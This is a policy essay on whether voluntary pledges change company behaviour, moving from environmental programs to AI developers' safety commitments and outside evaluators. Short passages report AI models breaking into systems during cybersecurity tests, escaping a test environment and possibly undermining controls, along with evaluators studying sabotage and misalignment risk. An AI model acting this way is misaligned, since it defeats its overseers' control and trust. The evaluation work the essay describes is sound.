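A utility could have good reasons to sign late and do nothing. Nine months after the ceremony, a nonprofit put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly for "failing to participate" in Climate Challenge. Signing was an easy way to stay off such a list. Then, in October 1996, the Department of Energy announced that members had pledged almost half of the cuts the United States had promised at the 1992 Earth Summit. A utility that joined after that could expect the program to look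 successful without its help.

The study's estimate of how much early joiners improved is too large to take literally. It implies that joining early would cut an average utility's emissions from 0.69 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in 1996 to 0.204 in 2000, a 70% reduction. Few utilities could replace that much coal in four years. The study modeled the level of each utility's emissions rather than the change in them, so some early joiners may have been cleaner before they joined. It also included only 21 late joiners, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement among them.

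#### Why the firm joined

Motives are harder to observe than dates, so researchers have to ask firms about them. In *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs*, Delmas and Keller (2005) surveyed members of WasteWise, the EPA's solid-waste program. Joining was free, and members were supposed to set goals and report their results every year. Only about 150 members, roughly a fifth, did so in 1999, and the EPA had never removed anyone for failing to report.

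Members were more likely to report if they had joined to improve their relations with the EPA or to learn how to reduce waste, and less likely if they had joined because it cost nothing. The difference makes sense because the EPA, unlike local residents, could see who had reported. A company had to report to impress the EPA, but it could impress its neighbors just by advertising its membership. Members whose chief executive supported the program also reported more often.

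Delmas and Keller found that late joiners reported less, but the evidence is limited. Of the members that joined from 1995 to 1999, only the 1999 group differed significantly from the founders. The researchers sent out the survey in December 1999, so some of that group may not have had a year's results to report.

The survey has other problems. Only 106 of 947 members replied, and 64 of those respondents were reporting to the EPA, a far higher share than in the program as a whole. Respondents were also describing their motives after the fact. A manager whose company had never filed a report might say it joined because membership was free, to avoid admitting that it forgot to report. Members can also file reports without reducing waste, but outsiders can't tell whether a member that never reports has done anything.

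### Who is watching

A regulator can influence both whether firms join and what they do afterwards. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines this using data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act. Some had committed to police themselves under an EPA policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations.

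Plants were more likely to follow through on that commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely to if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were also less likely to improve.

These findings complicate the case for regulatory threats. A threat may get a reluctant firm to sign, but a firm that signs to end a threat has what it wanted once it signs. Routine inspections continue after signing, so they still give the firm a reason to do the work. The result for poor performers is also a problem for sponsors, who often want to reform those firms most. But Short and Toffel couldn't assign threats at random, and regulators probably threaten plants they already distrust, so part of the apparent effect may come from the kind of plant that gets threatened.

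Customers can do some of the monitoring of whether companies follow a standard. For *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards* (2006), Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor surveyed Chinese companies certified under ISO 9000, an international quality management standard. All the companies had passed an audit, but some used the standard in their daily work and others mostly ignored it. Companies followed it more faithfully when their customers cared about it, monitored them and were likely to punish a supplier that fell short. The companies described their own behavior, which probably makes them all look better than they were, but their answers still show that companies that pass the same audit can differ greatly in how closely they follow the standard.

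Public attention may work in a similar way. *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement* (Zhang and Khanna, 2020) models two opposite effects of joining a program. Regulators and the public trust the company more, which lets it pollute more. But activists can accuse it of greenwashing (claiming environmental virtue it doesn't have), and that risk grows with its emissions. In the model, a large polluter therefore has to improve after joining, while a small one attracts little attention and can relax its efforts.

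Zhang and Khanna tested the model on 33/50. They compared plants that joined in 1991 with plants that never joined, and used the data to set the emissions level that separated small polluters from large ones. Small polluters that joined released an estimated 113% more than they would have outside the program, while large ones released 55% less. When they added plants that joined later, they no longer found that small polluters got worse, but large polluters still cut their releases almost four times as much. The evidence that large members improve more is therefore stronger than the evidence that small ones get worse. Both findings depend on a dividing line chosen to fit the data, which makes it easier to find a difference by chance.

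### Vague goals, missing checks and the case of ISO 14001

Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine earlier studies, covering more than 30,000 firms, to compare participants in voluntary environmental programs with other firms. According to EPOnline's *Study*, a trade-press account of the results, non-participants performed 7.7% better than participants overall and 24% better than members of self-monitored programs. Darnall blamed weak goals and the lack of outside checks, which lets members take credit without doing the work. A company that sets its own specific, difficult target may achieve more than a company that meets a program's vague target.

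A pooled figure like 7.7% is hard to interpret. The nine studies measured different things, including pollution, recycling and time spent in violation of the law, in programs for businesses ranging from chemical plants to ski resorts. Pooling them also doesn't remove selection bias. If adverse selection makes poor performers more likely to join programs without checks, those programs will look bad even if they have no effect.

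Even so, programs with outside audits did better in the synthesis, and the main one was ISO 14001. To get this certificate, a plant needs an independent auditor to approve its environmental management system, but the standard sets no limit on emissions. In two 2005 studies of more than 3,000 US plants, Potoski and Prakash found that certified plants complied better with air pollution law and reduced their toxic emissions more than uncertified ones.

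Other researchers have reached mixed conclusions about ISO 14001. According to the review in the 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues, Toffel found in 2006, with a different method, that certified plants cut emissions more. King and colleagues found in 2005 that outsiders could learn from certification about a plant's efforts to improve its management system, but that certification wasn't associated with lower emissions. Michael Russo found in 2009 that early adopters had lower emissions, and that emissions fell the longer a plant was certified. His result supports the idea that early joiners are more serious, and suggests that two or three years may be too soon for an evaluation.

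Audits seem to have worked for ISO 14001 but not for Responsible Care, which is puzzling because the chemical association modeled its certification on the ISO standard. The most likely explanation is that plants chose ISO 14001, whereas the association imposed audits on all its members at once. A manager who volunteers for an audit has often already decided to improve the plant. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this, but no correction can fully account for managers' intentions. If so, outsiders can use a certificate to identify serious firms, but certification does much less to make other firms serious.

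Another possibility is that the two kinds of plant faced different customers. One of Ford's suppliers could lose a contract if it lost its ISO 14001 certificate, whereas a chemical company that failed its Responsible Care audit would have to explain itself mainly to its own trade association.

A program can also change what firms do without auditing them. Nobody audited the plants in 33/50, yet McGuire and colleagues found that members did more to control pollution, especially by treating waste, the EPA's less favored method. Members of an unaudited program may make real changes but choose the ones that disrupt their business least.

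### Why symbolic participation can last

One would expect a program in which many members do nothing to lose its reputation and collapse. Suppose the public would value a member's promise at $10 million a year if it knew the firm was keeping it, and at nothing if it knew the firm was not. Keeping the promise costs $6 million a year. If the public knows that 80% of members keep the promise but not which ones, it will value every membership at $8 million. A member that keeps the promise then gains $2 million a year, and one that does nothing gains the full $8 million.

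If the sincere share falls to 50%, membership is worth $5 million, and each sincere member loses $1 million a year. That member can stop doing the work or leave, and either choice lowers the value of the label for the other members. Economists call this a market for lemons. In the used-car trade, buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars stop selling.

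King and Lenox argue that a program can make this problem worse by acting as a "smoke screen". Without Responsible Care, each company would have responded to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could have learned something from the differences. Once every company had adopted the same codes and language, good and bad performers looked alike.

Yet King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving Responsible Care between 1991 and 1996, or that dirty ones were rushing to join. The public probably had little idea how many members were sincere, so the label kept its value for longer than it deserved. King and Lenox needed a federal register, a database of employees and a lot of statistical analysis to compare members with non-members, and few other industries publish such data.

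Sincere members may also gain enough from a weak program to tolerate members who change nothing. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King measured how much an accident at one chemical company harmed the others. This harm increased after a major crisis in the industry and decreased after companies set up Responsible Care, their self-regulatory program. A careful company that feared blame for someone else's accident could therefore benefit from the program even if many members had changed nothing.

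Leaving is risky for the firms that do the most. Delmas and Montes-Sancho point out that the early joiners of Climate Challenge were the most visible utilities and faced the most political pressure. If they had quit in protest at the late joiners, they would have drawn attention and might have ended the agreement that was protecting them from a law.

Sincere firms can look for another way to stand out instead of leaving. By 2002, outside supporters had lost interest in Responsible Care and companies had begun to distance themselves from it, which was one reason for the new audits. A second label that is harder to earn can again distinguish sincere firms from other members, but only if outsiders believe it.

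The American nuclear industry avoided much of this problem. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The institute has twice taken its findings about a plant to the federal regulator, which then inspected the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. A utility that ignored its peers therefore risked losing its license. King and Lenox conclude that a program probably needs "informed outsiders" who can see what members are doing and punish them. The comparison has limits because nuclear operators were few and regulation reduced competition between them, which made it easier to cooperate.

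### Warning signs

Outsiders can look for signs of symbolic participation in any program, including an AI pledge, mostly by using public documents. Signs about a program's goals, checks and penalties have better evidence because they recur across several studies. Signs about a firm's timing and motives come from one or two small studies each, so they justify a closer look at a firm but don't prove that it is cheating.

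| Warning sign | What to check |
|---|---|
| The goals are vague | Could two people disagree about whether a member had met them? |
| Auditors check procedures but not results | Could a company pass the audit and still do the harm the program is meant to prevent? |
| Breaking the promise has no consequence | How many members has the sponsor suspended, expelled or publicly named? |
| Members don't file the reports they promised | How many reports are there, compared with the number of members? |
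| Regulators or customers relax once a firm joins | Do they still inspect members as often and as strictly as other firms? |
| The firm joined late | Did it sign after the sponsor had declared success, or after critics had attacked it for staying out? |
| The firm joined under a direct threat | Did the threat end when it signed? |
| The firm has a poor record | How often did it break the law or earlier promises before it joined? |
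| Joining required no money or work | What did the firm have to do before it could use the program's name? |
| Senior managers aren't involved | Who signed, and which executive is responsible for keeping the promise? |
| Members improve no faster than non-members | Is there a measure that covers both groups, from before the program began? |

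## Have AI developers done what they promised?

AI developers have been making pledges long enough for outsiders to check some of these signs. The most detailed check is Wang and colleagues' study of the sixteen companies that accepted the White House commitments between July 2023 and July 2024.

### The White House commitments

The eight promises are too broad to mark as simply kept or broken, so the researchers split them into 30 smaller items, using phrases from the text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three items: secure storage, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights. A company earned a point if documents it had published by December 31, 2024 showed that it had done what the item described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled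 the rest.

The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI did best, with 25 out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). No other company scored above 53%. Apple did worst, with four points (13%), but it had joined only five months before the cutoff.

| Promise | Average score | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated content | 92% | Fourteen companies got full marks |
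| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do |
| Study societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had enough power |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI shared non-public information with the government |
| Test models before release | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every risk the text names |
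| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The paper also gives the last average as 23%, because one table gives Palantir full marks for protecting model weights and the text gives it zero.

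The 92% average for marking content is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. Cohere, which makes text models, earned four of its 13 points this way. But the eight companies that did make audio or image models still averaged 84%, more than for any other promise.

A company that scores zero may still have acted on its promise, because the scores depend on what companies disclose, and only the promise on public reporting obliges them to publish anything. For example, a company that guards its weights well but never describes how would score zero for security. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a thief could use the details. However, each of the three security points went to at least one company, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves. Companies have less excuse for not publicizing rewards for reporting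 vulnerabilities, because outsiders need to know about a reward to be attracted by it.

The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse material there. Some of the companies' claims earned no point, however. Salesforce, for example, cited a program that pays people to find security flaws but didn't say that the program covered its AI systems.

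Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* got similar results when she asked the first seven companies, a year after they signed, what they had done. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found progress on testing, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing information, public reporting and the reporting of flaws by outsiders.

### The Seoul frameworks

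The Seoul commitments are easier to check because signatories agreed to produce a particular document, a safety framework, before the Paris summit of February 2025. Four companies later joined the original 16, bringing the total to 20 by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's count. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list maintained by the evaluator METR.

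| Framework | Signed in May 2024 | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) | |
| Not published | Inflection, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | 01.AI, MiniMax |

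Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when the Seoul summit began. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in early February 2025, as the deadline arrived. xAI had only a draft by then. It promised a final version within three months but took until August.

Nine of the 11 American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. The American companies face more scrutiny from the researchers and journalists who follow these pledges. Many of the non-American companies also had models further behind the leading ones, and a company with no dangerous model has less to put in a framework. Inflection probably also had less to include, since Microsoft had hired most of its staff two months before it signed.

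A company can publish a framework that satisfies the Seoul text and still promise little. In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from each of its rivals would have scored 52%. Most companies set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and didn't specify which capabilities would make them stop development. SaferAI promotes this style of risk management, so a company that controls risk in some other way would score badly.

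Companies can also rewrite a framework after publishing it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its general promise to pause. In its list, METR records that a framework exists but doesn't endorse its contents.

### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the winter 2025 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 35 measures and eight outside experts assigned the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta, xAI, Zhipu and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that outperforms humans.

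Meta had signed both the White House and Seoul commitments by then and DeepSeek had signed neither, yet they got the same grade. Signing the two pledges therefore doesn't guarantee much. But the institute has a stake in the grades, because it campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence and low grades help its case. Using outside experts reduces that problem but doesn't remove it, because the institute chose both the experts and the measures.

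The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades only what companies disclose. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although one would expect it to rise if the pledges were steadily making companies more open. The average fell partly because the researchers revised the questions and added companies that disclose little, such as xAI, which scored 14. Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, who help run the index, also worked on the White House study, so the two projects share assumptions about what companies should publish.

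How open a company appears depends heavily on which of these measures is used. IBM scored 95 on the 2025 index, the highest of any company, but only 53% on the White House commitments, and it never published the kind of framework it promised in Seoul.

### Do the predictors of symbolic participation hold?

Studies of environmental programs suggest that late joiners do less, that vague goals change little, and that members prefer the cheapest parts of a program. The AI data allow only a rough test of each idea.

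The seven companies that accepted the White House commitments in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Both groups had more than 15 months before the researchers scored them, so the extra two months can't explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. Some of the September companies, such as Palantir, mostly don't develop their own frontier models, so promises about testing models and securing model weights made little sense for them.

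Membership of the Frontier Model Forum predicts the scores even better. Its six members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The six members are all the July signatories except Inflection, so Inflection is the only company whose score can help distinguish the effect of signing early from the effect of membership. It scored 37%, below the September average. This is evidence against early signing as an explanation, but only weak evidence, given what had happened to Inflection's staff.

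Ten of the original 16 signatories to the Seoul commitments published a framework, as did two of the four that signed later. Four companies are too few to compare with the original group.

The companies' scores track the cost of each promise more closely than they track timing. All 16 companies earned the point for describing what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. All 16 belonged to a forum on AI safety, because each had joined the same government consortium. Far fewer showed that they had done expensive work, such as testing for every danger the White House listed. Companies have more reason to keep quiet about some of the costly measures, especially security, so the pattern may partly reflect secrecy. Some cheap promises also went unmet, including the one to help citizens understand AI.

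Companies averaged 55% on the promise on societal risks, which is one of the vaguest, with phrases such as "protecting children". They averaged 17% on protecting model weights, where the items are much more specific. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step toward a vague goal, so almost any company could find something to show. A high score on a vague promise is therefore a poor measure of how much the company changed.

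Other predictors can't be tested with these data. Nobody has asked the companies why they signed, as Delmas and Keller asked members of WasteWise, or scored them on the same 30 items as of June 2023, before the first pledge. The study also includes no companies that declined to sign. Without those comparisons, even a perfect score couldn't show that a pledge had any effect.

### Who can look inside the companies?

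A company can also break a promise without knowing it. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. A security blogger's commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier. Researchers who score public documents could not have found it either.

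Third-party verification, in which an independent body checks a company's conduct, could reveal more and expanded quickly in 2026. METR had already examined some of Anthropic's non-public evidence for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) then assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

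The terms of each arrangement determine how much the public learns.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What the company can do to their report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment, October 2026 | The internal version of the Risk Report | Veto or redact it |
| METR's team at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Much of what an employee can see | Redact non-public information, with no veto |
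| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Training, tests and internal use of models, within agreed limits | Redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, some of OpenAI's alignment tests, and transcripts | The same, and it bars results on models used only inside OpenAI |

#### METR at Anthropic

METR's October 20 review examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked the review but made no redactions. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much harm. They had little confidence in the safeguards and called Anthropic's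 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

By then METR had the employee-like access announced in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR evaluators have equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their findings. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture on more limited terms.

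In November METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The Seoul commitments let each company judge whether its models have crossed a threshold, and here an outsider with inside information publicly questioned that judgment.

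Readers can't check METR's reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to say that redactions had affected its conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The October review was published in full but was based on a single document, while the November assessment drew on far more evidence, most of which the public can't see.

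Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this work. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. It argues that METR would probably fail the conflict-of-interest rules for financial auditors, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR. METR's reviews since then have criticized Anthropic quite sharply, which is some evidence that those ties haven't silenced it. But the reviews don't answer the objection about authority, because METR can't make Anthropic fix the problems it reports.

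#### Assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI made both a specific promise and a vague one about outside evaluation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month the company signed the White House accord, which asks only for an independent external auditor or evaluator. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

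The four organizations assessing OpenAI have narrower access than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can request more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

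Restrictions on outside assessors may affect what they can conclude. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. By December 4, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the project. Nightingale's researchers said Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

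OpenAI says the program meets its commitments under the accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds this claim plausible but argues that the program falls short of Altman's pledge. The program could meet the accord and still fall short of the pledge, because the accord's phrase "an independent evaluator" covers a wide range of arrangements, while Altman's "employee-like access" is specific enough for critics to check. A company that wants to avoid visible failures therefore has good reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

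Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which puts it in the most credible class of auditor on Prakash's ranking. It will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused and give its full findings to the board committee that oversees safety. Prakash's ranking considers who pays the auditor, but an AI evaluator depends on the company for more than money. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, supplies the computers they use and controls what they can see.

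Even with better access, an evaluator could confirm that a company ran the tests it promised and still not know whether the model is safe. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accepted rules. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI safety has nothing similar, because companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could verify and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might resist human control.

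### Did the pledges change what companies do?

Much of the evidence suggests that companies promised what they were already doing or already planned to do. Three of the twelve frameworks existed before the Seoul summit. The companies that scored highest on the White House commitments were those whose businesses best fit the commitments. The 2026 accord requires an outside evaluator, but METR had already assessed four of the six signatories that spring.

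The best evidence that a pledge changed something is the timing of the Seoul frameworks. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs within the same two weeks in early February 2025, though no law required them to. They are very unlikely to have chosen those weeks independently, so the pledge's deadline must have affected at least the timing. The pattern resembles the clustering of builders' LEED scores at award thresholds and has the same limitation, since a company can meet a deadline for a document without doing much else. SaferAI's low scores for the frameworks suggest that some companies did little more than publish one on time.

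A company's own policy can also lead it to do new work. In October 2025, Anthropic published its first report on the danger that its models might sabotage human efforts. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), it did so "as practice for potential future Responsible Scaling Policy obligations". The policy later required regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic has disclosed embarrassing facts. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources among the topics in the August 2026 edition. Anthropic might have investigated such problems without the policy, but it would have had less reason to publish them.

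Outside checking had a clearer effect in at least one case. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by Claude, in July 2026, covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins but missed a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts. Staff came across them in August while collecting material to share with METR, and found the fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. It was already preparing the material for METR before it signed the White House accord, so the discovery can't be credited to the accord. But the episode does suggest that a company looks harder at its own records when an outsider is about to read them.

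## How far do findings from other industries apply to AI developers?

Most of the evidence on voluntary programs comes from chemical plants, power stations and other polluters. The argument for applying it to AI developers has four premises:

1. Safety work costs a company money and time, while much of the benefit goes to other people.
2. Outsiders can't easily tell careful companies from careless ones.
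3. Companies therefore do more when someone can check their conduct and reward or punish it.
4. AI developers don't differ from other companies in any way that would change these effects.

Askell and colleagues argue that the first two premises hold for AI. An unsafe system can harm people who never bought it, just as a car with bad brakes can hit a pedestrian. Customers also can't judge the safety of a complex model for themselves.

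The third premise has good support from environmental research, but it assumes that companies care mainly about profit. Askell and colleagues expect other motives to push almost entirely toward safety, since most people don't want to cause harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is less hopeful. Leaders who believe that the winner of the AI race will decide humanity's future have a reason other than profit to hurry.

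The fourth premise is the weakest, because AI developers differ from polluters in at least five ways.

### What is different about AI

**There are only a few developers.** Six AI companies can watch one another far more easily than the 1,500 or so firms in the main study of Responsible Care could, and each has a larger stake in its industry's reputation. Both differences make a pledge more likely to work. Even the wider group is small: METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies.

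But even a small club needs nearly every developer to join. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of mistakenly releasing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one does so is about 26% with six developers and 46% with twelve. Trout points out that this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, exists even if every developer means well.

AI has no public record of harm like the federal register of toxic releases that let researchers test Responsible Care, so AI developers can more easily join a commitment without acting on it. The older findings may be too optimistic for AI, because firms in 33/50 already had to publish their toxic releases, and that publicity probably caused some of the reductions.

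**The worst harm from AI is rare.** A factory can measure its emissions every year to see whether its efforts are working. Suppose a pledge cuts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of a decade without one would rise only from about 90% to 95%, so ten years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence of whether the pledge had worked.

Trout argues that competition makes developers fix frequent faults, such as false answers, because customers notice them, but gives developers much less reason to work on rare disasters. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect joint plans for responding to one, because whoever pays for such plans gets only a small part of the benefit.

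The chemical industry's Responsible Care program seems to have worked better on accidents than on emissions, even though accidents are rarer, so a harm's rarity doesn't always make self-regulation less effective. The studies of emissions could be too pessimistic about AI safety measures that also protect the developer, as preventing accidents protects a chemical company.

**Standards go out of date quickly.** Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading developers. A voluntary program can change its rules faster than a legislature can. But frequent revision gives companies more chances to weaken a promise, and outsiders have trouble telling that apart from a technical update. Fast change therefore favors starting with a voluntary program, but one that members can't revise alone.

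**Delay may weaken a developer's market position.** An AI developer that spends a month on tests may find that a rival has released a better model, whereas a chemical company that spends a month on a filter can still sell the same chemicals afterward. This makes promises that delay a release harder to keep. RAND compared seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care, and it cites competitive pressure as a reason to doubt that self-regulation is enough.

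How much a delay harms a developer is less certain. Askell and colleagues note that a company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and sometimes does better as a result. *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (Hunt, 2020) found that claims of a "race to the bottom" often lack empirical support. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a leading developer can stop some work for weeks and remain a leader.

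### How nuclear operators police one another

The best-known success of self-regulation in a dangerous industry is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American utilities' inspection body. The utilities founded it in December 1979 because of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which had frightened the public about every reactor, including the well-run ones. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main history of INPO, takes its title from this situation and describes how the utilities came to accept supervision by their peers.

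Twenty-six utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites around 2010. Every two years, about 20 INPO inspectors spent two weeks at each site. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone.

INPO grades each nuclear plant from 1 (best) to 5. At an annual conference, its president reads the grades to the chief executives in a closed room, and anyone whose plant got a 4 has to explain why on the spot. Rees describes this as a kind of management by embarrassment.

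INPO can also turn to people with more power. Starting in 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. Letters and extra inspections didn't solve the problems. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down, and an INPO panel then criticized the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

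Insurance adds a financial penalty. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), requires members to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight. It also charges lower premiums for plants with good grades.

The public doesn't see the grades. INPO argues that secrecy lets plant staff speak freely, and it fought a nine-year court case to keep its reports private. In 1985 an industry-commissioned review recommended naming the best and worst plants, but the utilities refused. Secrecy does less damage here than in most programs, because an insurer and a regulator still see the grades and can act on them.

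It is hard to say how much safer INPO made the industry. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over its first 30 years, but the NRC also changed its rules after the accident, and every utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare. INPO and the NRC also failed to catch serious damage in time at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, had warned in 1996 that the industry couldn't regulate itself and that the NRC lacked the resources or commitment to do the job.

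### How airlines share their mistakes

Most nuclear utilities had the unusual advantage of not competing for the same customers. Airlines do compete, so they are a better test of whether rivals can cooperate on safety. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons from each industry and conclude that industry groups have been key to improving safety in both. They address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators and the rest to industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum.

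In the United States, airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies work together in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. They study accident data, rank possible fixes and adopt the best ones voluntarily. In 1997 the team set out to cut the risk of death on commercial flights by 80% in ten years. The risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, partly because of newer aircraft and new rules.

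Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have also reported their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days.

*Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) proposes a similar team for AI. This may be the easiest part of either model to copy, because AI companies already have near misses to share, such as the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. A report on how an AI model got out of its test environment would help rivals prevent the same failure without revealing how to build a better one.

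Aviation also shows that competition can undermine safety. Boeing developed the 737 MAX to keep up with a new Airbus model, and its employees did much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf. Boeing staff misled the regulator about the plane's flight-control software. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

### Does frontier AI have the same conditions?

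*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, attributes the nuclear industry's success to peer pressure, fragile public trust that the companies shared, and a constant threat of regulation. AI developers face some of these conditions, but in weaker forms.

| Condition | US nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Mostly regional monopolies when they founded INPO | Direct rivals for customers and staff |
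| Shared reputation | One accident turned the public against the whole industry | Likely, but no comparable disaster has tested it |
| Inspection | Teams that include staff from other utilities | Outside evaluators at some companies |
| Insurance | The main mutual insurer requires INPO membership or an equivalent | Ordinary policies exclude or cap the worst losses |
| Regulator | Can take away a plant's license | The EU can fine a company or restrict a model; the US has no licensing system |

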